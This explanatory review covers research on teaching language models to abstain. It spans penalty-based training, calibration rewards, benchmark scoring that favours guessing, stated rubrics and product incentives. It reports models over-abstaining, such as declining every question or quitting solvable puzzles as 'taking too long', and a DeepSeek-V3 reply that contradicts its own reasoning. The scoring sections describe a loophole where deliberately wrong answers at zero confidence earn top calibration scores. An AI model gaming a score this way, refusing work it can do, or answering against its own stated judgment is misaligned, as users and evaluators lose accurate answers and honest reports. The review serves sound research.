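Models may need training to say "I don't know" because stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt may not be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt allowed "I don't know" and gave the scoring, with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models declined even once at any penalty, though they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong.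 The penalties had some effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o declined 5% with no stated penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100.

In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 described a problem about two salaries as ambiguous, mentioned the five-point penalty, and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then gave a wrong number. The same gap between reasoning and reply appears in other tests of reasoning models. These 11 models all date from 2025 or earlier. The four leading models of late 2025 that Kalai and colleagues tested also did badly under stated penalties.

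Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training, an approach they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested it on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They trained six copies of a model with 1.7 billion weights, each with a different penalty. The copy trained with no penalty solved about 84% of the puzzles and almost never declined. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got the remaining 3% wrong. Copies trained with moderate penalties declined between 60% and 95% of the hard puzzles but at most about 15% of the easy ones.

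Larger penalties made training unstable. At a penalty of 10, the model at one stage declined 97% of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering most of them. At 20, it ended up declining everything. The model that recovered still abstained too often on some puzzles. It declined 72% of the time on one puzzle that the model trained without a penalty had always solved, and in one attempt it followed the same reasoning nearly to the end before giving up. Of 44 abstentions the researchers read, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". A model that declines for this reason may have learned to give up on long problems, which is only loosely related to predicting that its answer would be wrong.

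### Why models collapse into silence

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the error penalty at 1 and varied the reward for declining to answer. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 with 2 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The figures are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

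| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's change from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance. It also roughly matches the prediction from the threshold formula. Before training, Granite was right on 47% of the questions when it had to answer them all. If it could not tell which of its answers were right, answering would be worthwhile at a threshold of 0.375 but not at 0.5. Qwen was right on 67.5%, just above the highest threshold, and continued to answer more than half the questions.

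So a model that declines every question may be following the best policy available to it if it can't reliably tell which of its answers are right. At a penalty of 10, this would have been true of the knights and knaves model if it couldn't tell easy puzzles from hard ones, because answering every puzzle with 84% accuracy loses an average of 0.76 points per puzzle. It could tell them apart, so it scored better than it would have by declining everything. A developer whose model starts declining everything can lower the penalty, but the underlying problem is that the model is poor at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right.

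The opposite failure occurs when the model almost never declines before training. On open-ended maths, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, even when the prompt invited it to. At that rate, a group of eight replies contains an abstention about once in 400 questions, so training rarely has one to reinforce. After reinforcement training with a reward of −0.25 for declining, the model's accuracy had risen from 46% to 66%, and it never declined. Terven and colleagues point to a related problem with the penalty. If every reply in a group is an answer, changing the threshold in their scoring rule shifts all the scores by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the change.

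One way around this is to teach the model to decline from examples before reinforcement training starts. Jha and colleagues compared R-Tuning's labels with a deliberately crude alternative that replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". The random version did better on maths, with 35% correct and 26% wrong, against 21% and 34% for R-Tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to how often the R-Tuning model declined. About 60% of its replies were "I don't know" by the end of the first stage, and it never recovered from this. Both models were trained with a score of −0.5 for declining. On that scoring, the better of them gets about −10 points per hundred questions, while the model that never declined gets 32.

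### Rewarding an honest confidence

Instead of training the model to decline, developers can train it to state an accurate confidence and let someone else choose the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer followed by a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

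The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. A wrong answer costs a full point at $q = 1$ and nothing at $q = 0$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it comes to

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best if it gives its likeliest answer and states its true chance of being right.

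If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The logarithmic score, another common measure, allows the same strategy even when combined with the point for a correct answer. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% would then have an expected reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

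Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs first. The model answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% when trained with the ordinary reward, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other data sets, that gap was 0.40 before any reinforcement training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. RLCR helped on unfamiliar questions, but confidence that is off by 21 percentage points on average is not much use for setting a threshold of 0.9. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward.

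A second model can also judge the first model's answers without changing them, though this requires running two large models. Damani and colleagues trained such a judge to compare with RLCR. For the models trained on HotpotQA, the judge's gap on the six other data sets was 0.24, nearly as good as RLCR's, but it was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 against RLCR's 0.68. When they trained and tested on maths, the judge ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

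### Training compared with an outside threshold

Two direct comparisons between training a model to decline and applying a confidence threshold from outside gave opposite results. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on hard competition maths, using a separate copy for each penalty $L$. They also trained a single copy with RLCR and showed its answers only when its stated confidence reached $L/(1+L)$.

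| Penalty | Threshold | Trained to decline: correct / wrong / declined | RLCR with a threshold: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 |

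The two approaches score about the same at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, training to decline earns nearly 19 more points per hundred questions, because it yields 20 more correct answers with about the same number of errors. But RLCR's results barely change between thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, presumably because the model seldom states a confidence in that range. The researchers applied the thresholds to the unadjusted stated confidence, and recalibrating it on a sample of checked answers might have narrowed the difference.

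Terven and colleagues reached the other result with Qwen3-14B, on short factual questions. In their scoring, a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, which is the three-way reward on a different scale. They trained four variants of the model to decline, three times each. They also left the original model alone and tried two ways of filtering its answers from outside. One was the model's own P(True) score, after calibration. The other was a selector, a small add-on to the model trained on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. These are averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

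| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
| Best of the four trained variants | 28% | 22% | +0.9 | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | +2.4 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | +4.2 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |

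The selector answered more TriviaQA questions and made fewer errors than either the best trained variant or P(True). Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve runs of the trained variants. Training to decline did help in an earlier round, where a model trained with a penalty scored about 17 points more per hundred questions than one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but it did not clearly beat a filter. On NQ-Open, every method lost points, including the selector, which had been calibrated on TriviaQA.

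Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Maths problems take a long chain of reasoning, during which a model trained with a penalty can learn when to stop and what to check, whereas a filter uses only the finished answer. Short factual questions give the model no chance to do this, because it either recalls the name or doesn't. Terven and colleagues also trained on few questions, 504 for each trained variant and 2,000 for the selector, and each of their models had to work at every threshold.

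Getting one model to adjust to every threshold seems hard. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on prompts that stated a different penalty from question to question, the share of problems it declined changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest penalty and the highest. Across the separately trained copies, it changed by 34 points. In the October 2026 study by Terven and colleagues, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by about 2 points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

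One advantage of keeping several copies is that they can work in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each maths problem to the most cautious copy first and passed it to a bolder one whenever the reply was "I don't know". This solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.6 attempts, while a majority vote among 16 attempts by the boldest copy solved 91.1%. However, the full chain rarely ended in "I don't know", and 10% of its final answers were wrong. Leaving out the boldest copy reduced that to 6.9%, with 88.5% still correct.

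A threshold outside the model is much easier to manage when the penalty for errors varies between customers or changes over time. A company can raise the threshold for a hospital and lower it for a quiz app without changing the model, although it has to recalibrate for each. With Reinforced Hesitation, the company would have to train and run a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

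## Why do the usual tests of language models reward guessing?

Reinforcement training with a right-or-wrong reward makes a model less likely to say "I don't know", and most of the tests that developers use to compare finished models score replies the same way. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why hallucination persists. They published this argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025 and in a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining produces false statements and that the tests give developers little reason to remove them.

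### Why pretraining produces errors

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if every statement in the text were true. Their proof shows that writing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect have separated them from the false ones.

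Suppose there is a set of plausible statements, some of them valid (the set $V$) and the rest errors (the set $E$). The judging task uses a mixture: half valid statements, as common as they are in the training text, and half errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if it counts a statement as valid whenever its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of the model's own output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of the mixture that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

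$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

If a person's birthday never appears in the text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the real one. The real date makes up half of the mixture, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

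The term $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the text. Kalai and colleagues treat it as a weak measure of calibration, though it concerns how well a model imitates text rather than whether its confidence matches its results. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the gap were large, the model could predict the text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

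A model can avoid errors if its $\delta$ is large. Suppose the text gives a date for 90% of people and "I don't know" for the other 10%. A model that always outputs "I don't know" is never wrong, but its $\delta$ is 0.9 because it imitates the text badly. The theorem therefore explains why pretrained models make errors, but it doesn't rule out training them to abstain later.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors to expect by using Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays do not appear there at all. A pretrained model gives dates about as often as its training text does, so it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and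 models rarely get them wrong.

The 20% is what the bound approaches with a great deal of data. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts that appear once, the theorem for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, this guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in the text and, for everyone else, gives random dates as often as the text would give real ones.

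The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the text helps to predict. Titles of books and papers usually appear in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some errors also occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it processes tokens rather than letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

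### Why a guess beats a blank

Developers have many ways to reduce hallucination after pretraining, but they usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a guess can only help. A model that guesses at 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right, compared with none for a model that admits ignorance.

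Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer. As long as some reply would earn the point, at least one reply has a chance above zero of being right, while abstaining has none. A model that guesses when unsure therefore never has lower expected accuracy than an otherwise identical model that declines, even though the guessing model hallucinates. Giving both models a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still helps whenever the search finds nothing.

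Test scores affect models only through the people who use them. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence of it. The experiments with right-or-wrong rewards show what happens when developers train a model directly on such a score. A leaderboard has less influence, because a company can still release a model that does worse on it.

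### How ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four public leaderboards in June 2025. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two are the leaderboards of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together they use ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
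|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice across many subjects | None |
| BBH | 23 varied hard tasks | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition maths | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad maths | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | None |
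| WildBench | Requests from real users | Some |

Even WildBench may score a partly made-up answer above an honest "I don't know". A language model rates each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that do not help the user in a meaningful way, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to "fair" replies that contain factual errors or hallucinations. Automatic graders in other benchmarks add to the problem by sometimes accepting long wrong answers, even in maths.

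The sample of ten benchmarks is small but influential. Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of them when presenting new models. Some of the ten have little to do with hallucination. One includes instructions such as writing 300 words without a comma, a task that seldom gives a model reason to say that it doesn't know. Other tests do reward abstention. One in HELM's wider collection includes questions such as which of two people probably planted a bomb, when all the model is told about them is their religion. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

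Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this measure has the same loophole as the Brier score on its own, since a model could get a perfect result by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

### Two OpenAI models on one test

Accuracy counts only right answers, so it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a declined question. When OpenAI announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, a version of GPT-5-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

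For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction never to abstain:

| Instruction | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Never abstain | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Never abstain | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

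When told to guess, GPT-5-mini has the slightly higher accuracy, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from caution, not a lack of knowledge. Its caution was also justified, because the instruction led it to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, which added roughly 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones.

A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking on the plain questions. GPT-5-mini gives 4.6 fewer correct answers per hundred than o4-mini but 56 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. At a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2, both below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

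The same comparison weakens the claim that leaderboards cause models to keep guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor, so the incentive to guess was evidently not strong enough to prevent the release.

### Stating the rules in the question

Penalising wrong answers is the obvious remedy, and some human exams do it. India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers or given equivalent credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues would also state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and would do this in the benchmarks that developers already use instead of creating more tests of hallucination.

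In the version they tested, a sentence after each question says when to abstain and how much credit abstaining earns. For a threshold of 0.75, it tells the model to abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be correct, and says that an abstention counts as 75% correct. This creates the same incentive as an error penalty of 3. For a threshold of 0, the sentence tells the model never to abstain and to make its best guess.

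A hidden penalty would be unfair to a model, as it would be to a student, because the penalty determines how confident either should be before answering. It would also force benchmark designers to agree on one penalty, although the right one depends on the question and the user. If the prompt states the penalty, the test is fair even when the penalty is arbitrary, and a single model can in principle be the best at every penalty. A tester can ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether, as the threshold rises, the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of those right. The preprint calls this "behavioral calibration", and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

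Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A test with no stated rule is closer to real use, and it could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. A developer who trained for open rubrics might end up with a model that abstains correctly when given the rule but otherwise keeps guessing.

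### The experiment with four leading models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran four leading models of late 2025 on all the SimpleQA questions. The method was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
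3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. If not, the system replies "I don't know".

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it. When the penalty is 0, the score is plain accuracy.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
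| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the plain questions, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the share of wrong answers, which is the gap between the first two columns of scores, also fell, from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. For every hundred questions, the check removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers and lost between 3 and 13 right ones.

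Once the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including 0. At a penalty of 0, however, abstaining could only lose points, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The small accuracy gains at that penalty therefore come from a second try at the question and are not evidence about abstention.

The table also separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of stating it. At a penalty of 1, the check helped all four models whether or not the rule was stated, so penalising errors is enough to make the check look worthwhile. Stating the rule also improved the models' own decisions. The rule alone raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check alone did. Claude also gained about as much from the rule alone as from the check alone, while GPT-5 and Gemini gained more from the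 check.

Kalai and colleagues found that models told the rule abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Without the check, however, the models still abstained too little to avoid the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be responding to the number in the rule or just to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026) separated these effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The study used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from three stages in the training of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave them 500 factual questions with the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

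| Average abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should make the models abstain more.

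The flat figures in the bottom row could be explained by abstention already being at 93%, which leaves little room for an increase. Four other models had more room, abstaining on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, but a higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 points. Moon also checked whether the models' decisions on individual questions were consistent across five thresholds. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the rule itself changes its confidence in its answer. Without the extra line, the models' decisions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the worst version.

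Moon tested whether the models understood the rule but didn't know how likely they were to be right. Each prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the probability was 80%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this task, but they also hardly adjusted to the threshold when deciding about their own answers without the probability.

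Training helped a little. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at 0.5, although it should answer fewer questions at a higher threshold. A version trained on four different thresholds answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. But what this version had learned was tied closely to the prompt's wording, since it went back to answering 93% of questions when the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words."

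These are small models, and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. But some evidence suggests that larger models have the same weakness. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, and in Mohamadi and colleagues' test, stated penalties of up to 100 had no effect on medical questions.

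Open rubrics can still be a good test, since a good test should expose models that ignore the rule, but the abstention rate alone can mislead. A benchmark that reported only that rate would have made Moon's models look very cautious at a threshold of 0.9, when they abstained just as often at 0.5. Moon recommends also reporting whether the decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model answers.

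### Rewards work better than penalties

How a prompt describes the scoring also matters. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for the model's confidence, a set of payoffs, and a short list of principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. By the threshold formula, a model should then answer only if it is more than 70% sure.

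Asked plain questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, the prompt raises the model's score from about −6 to +16 per hundred questions. However, asking this model for its confidence and keeping the most confident 56% of its answers would have worked slightly better, with only 32% of those wrong. I-CALM beat that method on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and, by a wider margin, on Llama 3 8B.

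Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, using a prompt without the principles. They measured how many of its likely errors the model withheld and how many of its correct answers it still gave.

| Correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Errors withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 48% | 90% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | 78% | 68% |

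Raising the penalty for an error to 100 made almost no difference, although GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when its confidence was above 99%. Making an abstention worth 40 times as much as a correct answer had a large effect. The model should then have declined every question, but it still answered two thirds of those it could get right. It was clearly not choosing its replies by their expected score.

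This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording is itself a reward for abstaining, and raising it hardly changed anything. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than how large the reward is. If so, a developer can make a model abstain more by mentioning a reward for it, but cannot precisely control how often it abstains by changing the size of the reward.

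Simply permitting a model to abstain gives even less control. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. In a separate test of their own prompt, they removed the request for a confidence estimate. GPT-5 mini then answered 25% of the questions, down from 56%, and many of the additional abstentions were on questions it would have got right.

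### Is hallucination structural?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is built into the transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current language models, rather than caused by incentives. A transformer learns which words go together and has no access to the things they refer to. Where its training text is thin, it continues with whatever fits the pattern. On this view, a low probability for a word means the wording is unusual, not that the model lacks knowledge, so no reward can teach it to abstain at the right moments. "I don't know" is itself a pattern of words, which appears when a prompt resembles earlier prompts that led to it.

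Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. They tested a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any answer it cannot confirm. They report that it let no false answers through in tests on questions about American rivers and about philosophers, and that prompting and fine-tuning the model to abstain did not achieve this.

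In its announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI responds to the general claim by arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A transformer must always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". The preprint gives the extreme case of a model that always outputs this and never makes an error. Kalai and colleagues agree with their critics more than the titles suggest, since they prove that pretraining alone will produce false statements. They derive this from training a model to imitate a body of text, whatever the type of network.

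The experiments on language models' confidence are evidence against the stronger claim that a transformer has no basis for abstaining. Signals such as P(True) and agreement between repeated answers separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though far from perfectly. Rewards can also teach a model to use such information. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the three-way reward removed far more wrong answers than right ones. If incentives changed only a model's style, right and wrong answers should have decreased in similar proportions.

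The Licensing Oracle's perfect record doesn't settle the question either, because a filter that passes only what a correct database confirms will make no errors whatever model it is attached to. It also blocks every true answer missing from the database, and the database would lack answers to most of what people ask a chatbot. The critics have a stronger case if the goal is to eliminate hallucination altogether. None of the trained models described so far came close to that while still answering a useful share of hard questions, and when a model repeats a misconception confidently every time, there is no uncertainty to trigger abstention. The preprint itself cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

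An outside check would not remove the problem with the tests, however. If it blocked even a few true answers along with the false ones, the safer system would rank lower on most of the ten benchmarks.

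## Why are product teams reluctant to ship a system that says "I don't know"?

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most SimpleQA questions, so benchmark scores alone do not determine what a company ships. Customers also matter, because they can see immediately that "I don't know" has not helped them but may never find out that an answer was wrong. A company can therefore profit from guesses that leave its users worse off.

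### The company's threshold and the user's

Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer is worth −9 and no answer is worth 0. The user then wants an answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct, because 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

The company also gains 1 from a right answer. It loses 0.3 whenever the user sees a non-answer, because some users get annoyed and a few leave. A wrong answer costs the company 9 as well, but only if the user notices the error and blames the product, which happens with probability $q$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the company does better by answering when

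$$p - 9q(1-p) > -0.3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{9q - 0.3}{1 + 9q}.$$

This is the earlier formula for costly abstention, $(L-a)/(1+L)$, with $L = 9q$ and $a = 0.3$.

| Chance that an error comes back to the company (q) | Company's error penalty (9q) | Company's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.27 | 0 (always answer) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.76 |
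| 1 | 9 | 0.87 |

The ten cases from the discussion of Chow's rule have confidences from 0.99 down to 0.55. At $q = 0.1$ the company should answer all ten, for an expected gain of 6.1. If it answered only the four with a confidence of at least 0.90, it would gain 1.8. For the user, answering all ten is worth −10.4, while answering only those four is worth 2.1.

With these numbers, unnoticed errors account for more of the conflict than annoyed users do. If the company lost nothing from non-answers, its threshold at $q = 0.1$ would rise only from 0.32 to 0.47. If it bore the loss from every error, its threshold would be 0.87, even if non-answers still annoyed users. But the company might lose much more than 0.3 from a non-answer. If it loses 0.9 or more, it should never abstain at $q = 0.1$.

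### What a visible non-answer costs

People rate non-answers very badly. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were abstentions, which read "I'm unable to answer that question", with or without a short reason. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

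Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then abstentions. On a five-point scale, they rated answers nearly two points above abstentions, but true answers only about three quarters of a point above false ones. They also rated the false answers as less accurate, so they seem to have valued getting a definite answer even when they doubted it.

Giving a reason for an abstention, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were only two abstentions. With four abstentions, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

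Ratings of the system as a whole, however, did not differ significantly between the groups, even when 22% of the replies were abstentions. These ratings covered trust, usefulness and willingness to use the system again. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who rated the always-answering system about 0.4 points higher. A company that relies on ratings of single replies could therefore overestimate how much abstention damages its product. But the participants did not personally need the answers and had no rival product to turn to.

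Participants also rated the abstaining system's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. They were right, because half the answers were false in every group. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether users would come to value a system whose abstentions did remove errors.

Hedging has drawbacks too. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the search engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal phrases instead, such as "It's not clear, but".

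| Group | Participants' accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Wish to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% | – |

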